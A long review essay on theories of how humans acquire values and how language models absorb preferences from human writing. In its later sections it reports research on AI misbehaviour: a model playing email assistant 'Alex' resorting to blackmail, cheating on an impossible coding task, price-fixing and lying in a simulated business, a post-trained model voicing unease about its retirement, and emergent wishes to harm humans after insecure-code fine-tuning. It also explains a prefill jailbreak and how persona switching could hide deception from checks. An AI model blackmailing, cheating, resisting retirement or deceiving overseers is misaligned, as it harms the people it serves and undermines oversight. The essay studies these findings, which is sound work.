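Pope and Turner call their account *shard theory*. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which causes the brain to produce a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In this theory, an adult's values are a large collection of shards, which explains how someone can be generous with friends and mean at work.

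ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared shard theory with psychological research and found that it fits what is known about conditioning, which depends heavily on context. The theory leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who gives up meat on principle stops eating it at home, in restaurants and on holiday, without needing a separate history of rewards for each.

Byrnes's account starts from a similar point. Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani, and there is no gene for liking Dani. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. In this account, the brain has a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and acquires its knowledge during life. The steering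 subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes wire it up, and it issues the rewards.

Byrnes's account differs from shard theory mainly in how much detail it gives about the inborn social rewards. *Social drives 1* proposes four, all produced by one circuit. Which one a person gets depends on whether they see another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about them.

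| | The other person's mind is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about them |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy*: it feels good when the friend is happy | *Approval*: it feels good when the friend thinks well of them |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude*: it feels good when the enemy suffers | *Provocation*: it feels good to pick a fight |

To produce these rewards, the circuit needs some sign of what another person feels. Byrnes suggests that the thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons as "my stomach is getting punched", so watching someone get punched produces a faint cringe. The steering subsystem can respond to the cringe without access to the thought that caused it.

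Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that approval matters most for adult life because it also works when the admirer is imaginary. Someone saving for a car feels proud today imagining what their friends would say, so they don't have to wait three months for the reward. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day in most people. It would explain how an inborn drive can motivate someone to save for a pension.

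Beren Millidge gives language and culture a much larger role. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge describes values as mostly linguistic concepts to which the brain has attached a positive or negative charge, but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. In this account, when a child hears "fair" and "generous" used alongside "good", those words take on its positive charge. Similarly, a person who approves of one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside a second will tend to approve of the second too, even if the two have no logical connection.

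In Millidge's view, hunger and cold control behavior when they are severe, but someone who is fed and housed gets few strong inborn rewards. Such a person falls back on asking "what should I do?", and their culture provides the answer. Byrnes's account conflicts with this. If imagined approval produces a reward thousands of times a day, inborn rewards are frequent even in a comfortable life. Culture then determines what people admire, but an inborn reward still motivates them.

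Miller argues that more is inborn than any of these accounts proposes, and defends research on evolved systems for recognising kin, detecting cheats, choosing mates and avoiding death. Miller also expects the brain's rewards to resist outside influence, since anyone who could rewire what another person wants could exploit that person. Something that has to be learned can still be an adaptation. Miller cites an argument by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, that genes don't encode what the environment reliably supplies. For example, every child will see things fall, so genes needn't encode gravity. On this reading, Miller and Byrnes disagree less about whether people learn their values than about how many specialised mechanisms guide that learning.

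### Telling what is inborn

Miller's main evidence is *heritability*, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. For behavioural traits, it tends to rise with age. Miller argues that it should fall if genes supply a few crude rewards and upbringing shapes everything else. Byrnes expects it to rise. A girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing may never come across it in a sheltered childhood, but as an adult she'll probably meet the arguments and like them. Both accounts fit the finding, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Heritability is also a poor measure of how genes shape what all humans share. Genes give nearly everybody two legs, but the heritability of leg number is low because the few differences are mostly due to accidents.

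Hypotheses about a particular preference are even harder to test. Miller's approach allows for an evolved system for avoiding death. Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn fear of death as such, and thinks they learn it. A third possibility, raised in the comments on Turner's essay, is that any creature able to plan will avoid dying because death would end its plans. All three predict that adults will look both ways before crossing a road, so that behavior can't show which is right. Experimenters can control everything a gosling sees on its first day, but they can't raise children without any talk of death to see whether they still come to fear it.

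Even when studying animals, researchers can stop investigating a behavior too soon once they call it "inborn". The zoologist Konrad Lorenz treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as an instinct. In the 1950s Daniel Lehrman pointed to work by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Miller makes the opposite complaint, that researchers who call jealousy "learned" stop asking what it is for.

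The evidence for an inborn wish to be liked is typical of the evidence for inborn drives, in that it makes an inborn reward plausible but doesn't rule out learning. Byrnes observes that children crave admiration very early, that the wish seems to exist in every culture, and that it varies between people and is nearly absent in some psychopaths. Byrnes would also be more pleased to be liked by Tom Hanks than by an obscure official, even one who could do far more for Byrnes's career. But small children have plenty of chances to learn that pleased adults are useful, and a habit that began that way might persist in adults who no longer need it.

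There is a little direct evidence from the brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews maps of the cell types in the mouse brain. The cortex has far more neurons than the hypothalamus and brainstem, but much less variety. That pattern would be expected if evolution enlarged the learning part of the brain, the cortex, by repeating one general design, and built the steering part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, out of many special circuits. The maps are independent of Byrnes, but Chen and Macosko took the two-part idea from Byrnes, so their agreement is not independent support for it. The variety of cells also doesn't show how many of them serve social feelings, since swallowing alone needs an elaborate circuit, according to the paper. More relevant to social feelings are the cases it cites in which electrical stimulation of the steering regions made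 people feel shame or despair.

Claims that a preference is universal need evidence from many societies. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. In a 1966 study by Segall and colleagues, American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suspected that growing up among square-cornered buildings produces the illusion. If something as basic as judging length depends on culture, tastes and moral feelings might too.

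Moral rules vary between cultures. A comment on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* points out that the same species produced both the Jains, who try to avoid harming even insects, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. This is evidence against detailed inborn rules about violence, but an inborn wish for approval could have driven both groups. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have trained people to follow norms since early in human history. A reader of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* objected that approval might explain how a norm lasts better than how it begins, since somebody must first have had another reason to disapprove. Byrnes answered that social patterns can begin for non-social reasons and attract approval later. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit any mechanisms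 specialised for norms and argues that more evidence supports a cultural explanation.

People probably learn the detailed content of their values, and inborn rewards of some kind probably guide that learning. Nobody has yet shown how many of those rewards are social, or how much they continue to correct an adult's values once those values have been learned.

### An AI without the inborn rewards

That last uncertainty matters for an AI that learns from human writing, because the AI receives the products of human learning without the rewards that guided that learning. Millidge is optimistic that if people get their values mainly from language, a system trained on the same language should form similar concepts of fairness or kindness. It would also lack hunger and lust, which often lead people to act against the values they profess, so AI systems could be "as we say, not as we do". Millidge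 is less sure that current training methods reliably make a system care about the concepts it has learned.

Byrnes's account gives more reason for worry. Byrnes argues that the human brain unlearns a desire once it stops predicting reward. A language model that copies a human desire has no sympathy or approval reward to maintain it. The desire won't fade while the model's parameters stay fixed, but it might if developers keep training the model with rewards for something else. Byrnes accepts that today's language models behave somewhat as if they wanted approval, because they imitate people who do, but doesn't know whether this will last as they become more powerful. An AI built mainly on reinforcement learning would have no such desire unless programmers put it there, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that.

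Under shard theory, an AI would develop values tied to the situations in which its training rewarded it. Pope expects that developers can steer this process indirectly, much as genes do in people. If Miller is right that people have many specialised inborn mechanisms, text will mostly record how those mechanisms respond to situations people have already met. In a new situation, a person would still have the mechanisms, but the AI would have to guess from the record.

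Further training could show which of these accounts is closest to the truth. Suppose developers took a model that had learned kindness from text and trained it for a long time on tasks where kindness didn't affect the reward. On Millidge's view, the concept should survive, since the model would still need it to understand people. On Byrnes's view, the model might still describe kindness well but become less likely to act on it.

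## What human writing records of these values

AI developers can collect only what people have written, not their inborn rewards. A feeling can drop out or change at several points before an account of it reaches a training set. Sexual jealousy is a useful example because it is common, unpleasant and embarrassing to admit.

Most jealousy probably passes without leaving any text behind. Suppose a woman at a party sees her husband laughing with a colleague, feels a pang for a few seconds and does nothing about it. On the way home she says that the colleague seemed nice, and if she keeps a diary, she writes a line about the food. If she had thrown a glass at her husband, the other guests would have told their friends. If she had shot him, there would be a police report, a trial transcript, newspaper coverage and perhaps a true-crime book.

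Mild jealousy is much rarer in writing than in life, and murderous jealousy is much more common. Writing also turns a wordless pang into a story with a cause, a victim and usually a moral. Some writing does record everyday jealousy. On anonymous forums, people admit to reading a partner's messages, which they might never tell a friend.

Readers and publishers then affect which writing survives. *Othello* has stayed in print for four centuries, while most letters from ordinary jealous husbands have been lost. Finally, developers choose pages for the training set. If they filter out sexual and abusive material, they may also remove some honest confessions. These choices plausibly change the record in the ways described, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

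### What survives retelling

Researchers can directly study the stage where people pass a story on. In a *transmission chain*, a laboratory version of the telephone game, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. People tend to preserve unpleasant events better than pleasant ones, and news about people better than news about the weather.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five such experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, allowed it to leave things out, and then gave it its own summary to shorten again. Each experiment had five chains of three steps. They measured what proportion of each kind of information survived.

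ChatGPT's summaries tended to keep the same kinds of material as people's. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, they kept negative details, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold, more often than positive ones, such as a move to business class, by about 12 percentage points. The story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, and the summaries mostly made these negative. They kept social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, more often than details such as the weather, by 32 points. They kept warnings that a product could cause injury more often than its other features, by 52 points. The smallest effect was for gender stereotypes. The summaries kept a wife cooking for her husband's boss more often than the same wife going out for drinks with friends, by 6 points.

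Acerbi and Stubbersfield think people have most of these biases because they were useful on average to our ancestors, for whom missing a threat was more harmful than missing good news. ChatGPT has no such ancestors, but people were choosing which stories to repeat long before anyone trained a model on them, so the training text would already contain a lot of the material people prefer. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, also treats the result as a sign that the biases exist in culture outside the laboratory.

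That is a reasonable explanation, but the biggest effect is weak evidence for it. The warnings came in a report meant to help a friend who wanted to buy, for example, running shoes, so any sensible summary would mention sprained ankles before smelly fabric. This objection doesn't apply to the gender stereotypes, where the effect was small. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings by then, so the biases needn't all come from the text. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that if models only reproduced the biases in human language, biases that seem peculiar to models would be hard to explain.

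People had kept gossip about intense relationships no better than other social information, but ChatGPT clearly favoured the gossip. An affair might therefore take up even more space in a model's retelling than in a person's. ChatGPT also changed a story little after its first summary, whereas 55–60% of the words and concepts were new each time a person retold one, according to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*.

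Later experiments with newer models complicate the earlier results. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different dominant emotion. They ran 100 separate chains for each post. In each chain, Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the important parts to "the next AI agent" 100 times, then wrote a version for a human reader. A language model judged which emotion dominated.

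| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 retellings | Still dominant in the version for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger survived almost completely unless the text was meant for a person, in which case much of it turned into hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful has taught it to be upbeat with people. Disgust, which has helped stories spread in experiments with human retellers, nearly vanished within ten steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts and instructions differ from those Acerbi and Stubbersfield used in 2023, so this isn't a strict replication. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought the biases they found could plausibly persist in later models, but at least the preference for negative content now seems to depend on whom the model is writing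 for.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed text along chains of 50 steps with six models. Rude and abusive language disappeared almost at once. How positive the text became depended on the model and on whether it had to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. The researchers also compared two base models with their post-trained versions and found no large difference in the levels at which rudeness and positivity settled. They suggest that developers may have already removed much of the offensive material from the training data, though it may also be that most writing isn't abusive.

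### Whose writing it is

Even a faithful copy of the written record would over-represent some people. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They compared GPT's pattern of answers with the average person's in each of 65 nations, using survey responses from 94,278 people. GPT's answers tended to resemble a nation's less the more culturally distant that nation was from the United States. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance, the correlation was −0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfectly steady decline in resemblance with distance.

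GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. GPT most resembled the populations that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The resemblance extends beyond opinions to how people group things. When asked which two of *shampoo*, *hair* and *beard* go together, WEIRD people tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. On a set of such questions, GPT's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

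Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause. About 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, and English dominates the technology. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) offers some support. Of the five models it compared, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched WEIRD values most closely, and BLOOM, which its developers deliberately trained on dozens of languages, matched them least. But BLOOM is also a weaker model, and the GPT models' later training could explain part of the difference.

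Newer models show much the same skew. Atari said that repeating the survey with newer models and in Spanish changed little (MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. On questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, reduced the lean only slightly.

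The skew also appears in advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, on topics such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, set in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. The exact gap means little, because it compares other models' scores for the advice with people's answers to a loosely related survey question. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes, but Japan also had the most individualist survey answers of the ten, so advice that varied too little between countries would produce the same result.

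The text may still record evolved preferences, since people in Lagos and Oslo presumably both dislike pain and feel jealous. But a preference that appears in a model trained mostly on Western writing is evidence about Western writers rather than about everyone. The model's values could also be a poor guide to preferences that WEIRD people express less strongly, such as group loyalty or respect for authority.

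How much the skew matters depends on the subject. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) reports that in the World Values Survey, how far a country's culture stresses individual autonomy over ties to the group predicted attitudes to sexual and personal matters, but not to violence and dishonesty. Text from a few rich countries is therefore likely to be a worse guide to what people elsewhere think about an affair than about a theft. Jeripity Venkata's results fit this, since the advice differed most from local views on women's careers and marriage.

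Models don't reliably correct for this skew when asked to describe other people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study by Zewail and colleagues that asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the predictions overstated moral concern in Western countries and understated it elsewhere, even when the researchers asked in local languages. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' answers also vary far less than real people's within a country, so minority views that exist in the training text may hardly ever appear in the output.

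### Depicting a motive and endorsing it

Human writing records both kindness and coercion, although writing for an audience might be expected to favor acceptable conduct. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) describe everyday writing as full of politeness, mutual aid and self-sacrifice, but treaties, debt negotiations and histories of colonial rule are also full of one side forcing terms on another. Heylighen mentions the wars, coups and poisonings among rivals for a throne. Crime novels and the evening news contain many more examples of people harming each other.

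The expectation holds fairly well for what writers recommend but poorly for what they describe. Few people publish defences of blackmail, but many have written plots that depend on it. Perez and colleagues' measure of rudeness could easily miss this difference, because a calm, courteous account of a massacre could score close to zero. Sornette and colleagues don't count how much text describes coercion, so the actual proportion is unknown.

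A writer can depict a motive without approving of it. A novelist who writes a convincing poisoner has to work out why the man hates his wife's lover, how he gets the arsenic and what he tells the police, but the novel may still condemn him throughout. A model needs both the motive and the condemnation to predict the text well, so it can learn how a jealous man plots a murder without learning that he is right to do so.

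Sornette and colleagues argue that this is enough to explain why models sometimes resort to blackmail in tests, as the email assistant Alex did. They see blackmail as an extreme case of ordinary hard bargaining, and think a model can reproduce it without malice or even a lasting aim when a scenario resembles those in which people have used threats. They also argue that training can suppress such behaviour only in some conditions. This second claim is harder to accept without evidence, but the low rate of blackmail in the released Claude doesn't refute it, because it is about behaviour under unusual pressure.

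A model may copy behaviour that a writer describes, even if the writer disapproves of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied *social proof*, the tendency to prefer what others have chosen, in ChatGPT-4o and Qwen. Both models followed reports of other people's behaviour even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about what those people preferred. They also copied behaviour explicitly presented as biased. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers on bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies in this way. Their four studies concerned economic choices, and the reports were in the prompt rather than the training data, so the results don't show that a model trained on crime novels would learn to behave criminally.

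### What people scarcely write down

People rarely write about some of their preferences. Heylighen calls the values people can state "only the tip of the iceberg", with most of the rest in drives and feelings they aren't aware of. Someone at a desk shifts position dozens of times a day to stay comfortable and never mentions it. Memoirists describe being thirsty when they were lost in a desert, but rarely when they had water nearby. A model may learn the words for such states, but that is different from having a body that needs water.

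Writers often leave out ordinary habits because readers can supply them. A novelist writes that a character went to bed, without adding that he took off his shoes and chose the side away from the draught. Writers are also more likely to mention a neighbour who never says hello than one who always does. Some of these habits do appear in children's books, etiquette guides and instructions for foreign visitors, where writers have a reason to spell them out.

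Hidden conduct is harder to recover from writing, because the people who know about it try not to reveal it. Anonymous confessions help, but they come only from people who wanted to confess. An affair that nobody discovers may leave only a few deleted messages, while one that ends in divorce can fill a court file. A model that learned about affairs from novels and court cases could reasonably predict that they get discovered.

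## How predicting text gives a model human preferences

Human preferences affect which words people write, so a model that takes account of them predicts better. These preferences therefore enter the model during pretraining, even though the pretraining penalty has no terms for fear, jealousy or kindness.

Suppose an email to a landlord contains the words "The boiler has been broken for three weeks and". The next words depend on what the tenant wants. A tenant who wants a quick repair might mention their baby and offer to stay at home on Tuesday, while one who is preparing to sue would list the dates of earlier complaints. Both continuations are grammatical, but the rest of the email usually contains clues to the tenant's aim.

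Suppose a collection of stories about people facing death is written half by thriller writers and half by writers of heroic sagas. Characters in the thrillers plead for their lives with probability 0.8. Characters in the sagas, who tend to make a dry remark instead, plead with probability 0.1. A model that can't tell the two kinds of author apart does best by giving a plea a probability of 0.45, and its average penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that uses clues in earlier sentences to tell them apart can predict 0.8 or 0.1, which lowers its average penalty to 0.41. Training therefore favours parameters that help the model infer who is writing and what their characters want.

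### A mixture of authors

A model usually has only partial evidence about who is writing. One can describe its prediction as a weighted average over the kinds of author who might be:

p(text | context) = Σ p(author | context) · p(text | author, context)

Here p(author | context) is the probability of each kind of author given the text so far, and p(text | author, context) is the probability that such an author would continue the text in a particular way. The formula describes the model's predictions and doesn't imply that its parameters contain a list of authors.

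Suppose a thriller writer's character pleads 80% of the time and a saga writer's character pleads 10% of the time. If the two kinds of writer are equally likely, the model's character pleads 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the time. If the story opens with longships and a blood feud, and this makes saga writers nine times as likely as thriller writers, the figure falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%. The model still has everything it learned about thrillers, including the 80% figure, so an opening typical of thrillers would make pleading more likely again.

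The weights on the possible writers keep changing as the text goes on. If a character in this apparent saga pleads anyway, the probability that the text is by a thriller writer rises from 10% to 47%, and the probability of another plea rises from 17% to 43%. A common trick for getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request works similarly. As Marks and colleagues explain, users write the start of the answer themselves, with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help you", because an assistant that starts this way is probably one that goes on to help.

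*Fine-tuning*, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, selected set of examples, might work like this too. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that each example acts as evidence about who is writing. A character who faces death without pleading is 4.5 times as likely in a saga as in a thriller (0.9 against 0.2). If fine-tuning worked exactly like updating on evidence, two such examples would cut the chance of pleading from 45% to 13%, again without changing the 0.8 chance that a thriller character pleads.

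Even if training gave all the weight to the saga writers, characters would still plead 10% of the time. If the rate fell to 1%, training must have shifted weight to other authors whose characters hardly ever plead, or changed what the model had learned about thrillers and sagas. It would be hard to tell which, because human writing is so varied.

### How much later training changes

The best evidence for reweighting comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although nothing in the training examples expressed such a desire. On the mixture account, a person who secretly adds security holes to someone else's program is more likely than most to be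 malicious, so the examples raised the weight on malicious characters in general. The same code no longer had this effect when researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, which a decent programmer might write on request.

In a stranger case, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States had 38 states. A nineteenth-century author would have written both, though the bird names have nothing to do with the number of states.

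There is also some evidence from inside models. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that made this kind of broad misbehaviour stronger or weaker when they adjusted it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the fine-tuning apparently drew on something the model had learned from those characters. Questionnaires provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models display different values depending on the profile a prompt gives them. People can also answer a questionnaire in character, so this alone doesn't show that a model lacks values of its own.

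Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what a model learned in pretraining. Small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned new abilities from scratch. Fine-tuned models also contain some internal features that their base models lack, although in one study these were less than 1% of all features.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, one of conversations and one of language exercises. They ran each combination three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases, including loss aversion and favouritism towards one's own group. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a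 model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, either without mentioning a number or after asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers scored how well each grouping fit the models' biases, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other developers had fine-tuned.

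Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the swap can't separate the effect of design from that of pretraining text. The fine-tuning didn't include RLHF, which might have changed more.

A bias that comes from pretraining may not be a human one. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A positive score means a bias in the human direction. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 but OLMo scored −0.32, the reverse of the human bias, although both had learned from human writing. Most versions kept the same sign when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data.

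### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can more easily trace a preference to human text when they can find the human concept inside the model. To study emotion concepts, researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Each result is a *vector*, a direction in which the model's internal activity can move.

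The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg and left the rest of the message the same, the "terrified" vector became more active.

The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers. They had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned the choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

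The same method changed how often Claude misbehaved. The table covers one of the scenarios in which Claude played an email assistant named Alex, and a task in which it had to add up numbers within an impossible time limit. All the changes in the table were small and equally strong.

| Change to internal activity | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
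| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |

Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't depend only on whether an emotion was positive or negative. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger made Alex tell the whole company about the affair and lose its leverage, a mistake a furious person might also make. On the coding task, strengthening "desperate" made Claude cheat more often without writing anything that sounded desperate, so a developer who read only its reasoning could have missed the cause.

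These experiments show that the vectors can drive behaviour, but they are less informative about how much the vectors contribute when nobody manipulates them. The researchers expect many other factors to be involved. However, they found that even without manipulation, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that produced the most blackmail.

There is fairly strong evidence that the vectors come from pretraining. Claude uses much the same vectors for the user, itself and characters called only "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors' activity in the base model correlated with their activity in the finished model, at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The two models also preferred similar activities, except that the finished model showed less preference for harmful tasks.

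Post-training changed the assistant's emotional tone. Its representations of "brooding" and "gloomy" became more active, while those of "playful" and "exuberant" became less active. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model said it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the post-trained model found something "unsettling" in the idea. Further training can evidently make an assistant sound more human as well as less human.

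### Whose preferences they are

Anthropic's researchers also looked for a vector that would show a character's underlying mood throughout a conversation, but found none that worked reliably. This makes it harder to attribute Alex's desperation to Claude itself.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of how the network relates to the assistant. Some people picture the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. Others compare it to an operating system running a simulation. On that view, the assistant may want things, but the network doesn't want them, just as the laws of physics don't want what people want.

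On an intermediate view, training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the network might learn to switch personas until one of them holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cared about it. Deception could arise in the same way. For example, a model might be able to play both Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might answer questions about them as Bob. Bob would be telling the truth, so a check for dishonest personas would miss the deception.

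Outside conversations, language models show little sign of hidden goals behind the character they play. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the code. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect them to appear in cases like this.

Another experiment is harder to explain if the model only predicts text. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* tosses a coin. Claude would calculate a probability involving dice if the coin landed heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side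 about 50%.

This preference shows up even when Claude is writing someone else's words. The network may have taken on the assistant's preferences, or the assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer. Whichever is right, the broad preference seems to come from post-training, since the base model lacked it. That fits the comparison of preferred activities, where the two models differed mainly over harmful tasks. A preference learned from text may therefore remain specific to particular characters until later training makes it more general.

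### Heylighen's argument

Heylighen gives two reasons for thinking that the preferences a language model learns from people are safer than those people evolved. One is that a language model has no process of keeping itself alive for values to serve. A living thing constantly rebuilds itself from food and other resources, and it dies if this process stops. On this account, values began as ways of distinguishing what keeps the process going from what threatens it. If a data centre loses power, by contrast, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen therefore credits language models only with acquired preferences, which a prompt has to activate, and not with inherent values, which serve an organism's own drive to keep going.

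The other reason concerns the *orthogonality thesis*, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about making paperclips and turn people into raw material. Heylighen answers that no machine could work by judging every possible action against one goal. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to check. An intelligent system needs a way to ignore nearly all of them. Animals rely on evolved values for this, which make a predator or a ripe fruit stand out.

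A language model continues text based on what it has learned is plausible. People mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so Heylighen expects plausible continuations to be mostly decent. After "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to write "evil" than "OK". Asked to design a paperclip factory, it will suggest machines and materials that an engineer might suggest, and it won't suggest using human flesh. Plausibility also constrains every intermediate step of a plan. Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to a language model because it learned its knowledge and its values together.

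This explains well why an ordinary request for paperclips doesn't produce a monstrous plan. It is less convincing as a general reassurance, because plausible behaviour isn't always decent. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations, as real companies have done. Heylighen allows that a model might pick up the idea of turning people into paperclips from commentary on Bostrom's thought experiment. That exception matters because Claude Opus 4 did name paperclips as its secret goal.

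Training can also change a model's values without removing the knowledge it learned alongside them. The model trained on insecure code could still program, but its apparent aims became very different. This is unsurprising on the mixture account, because kind and cruel authors know many of the same facts, and training can shift weight from one group to the other. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it isn't refuted even if training on human text usually produces human-like values.

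The argument from 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers shows that a system needs shortcuts, but those shortcuts needn't be human values. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, without studying human games. Heylighen accepts that computing power helps more with well-defined problems, and could reply that board games are much simpler than the world. That reply would leave open whether a system could learn equally non-human shortcuts for running a company.

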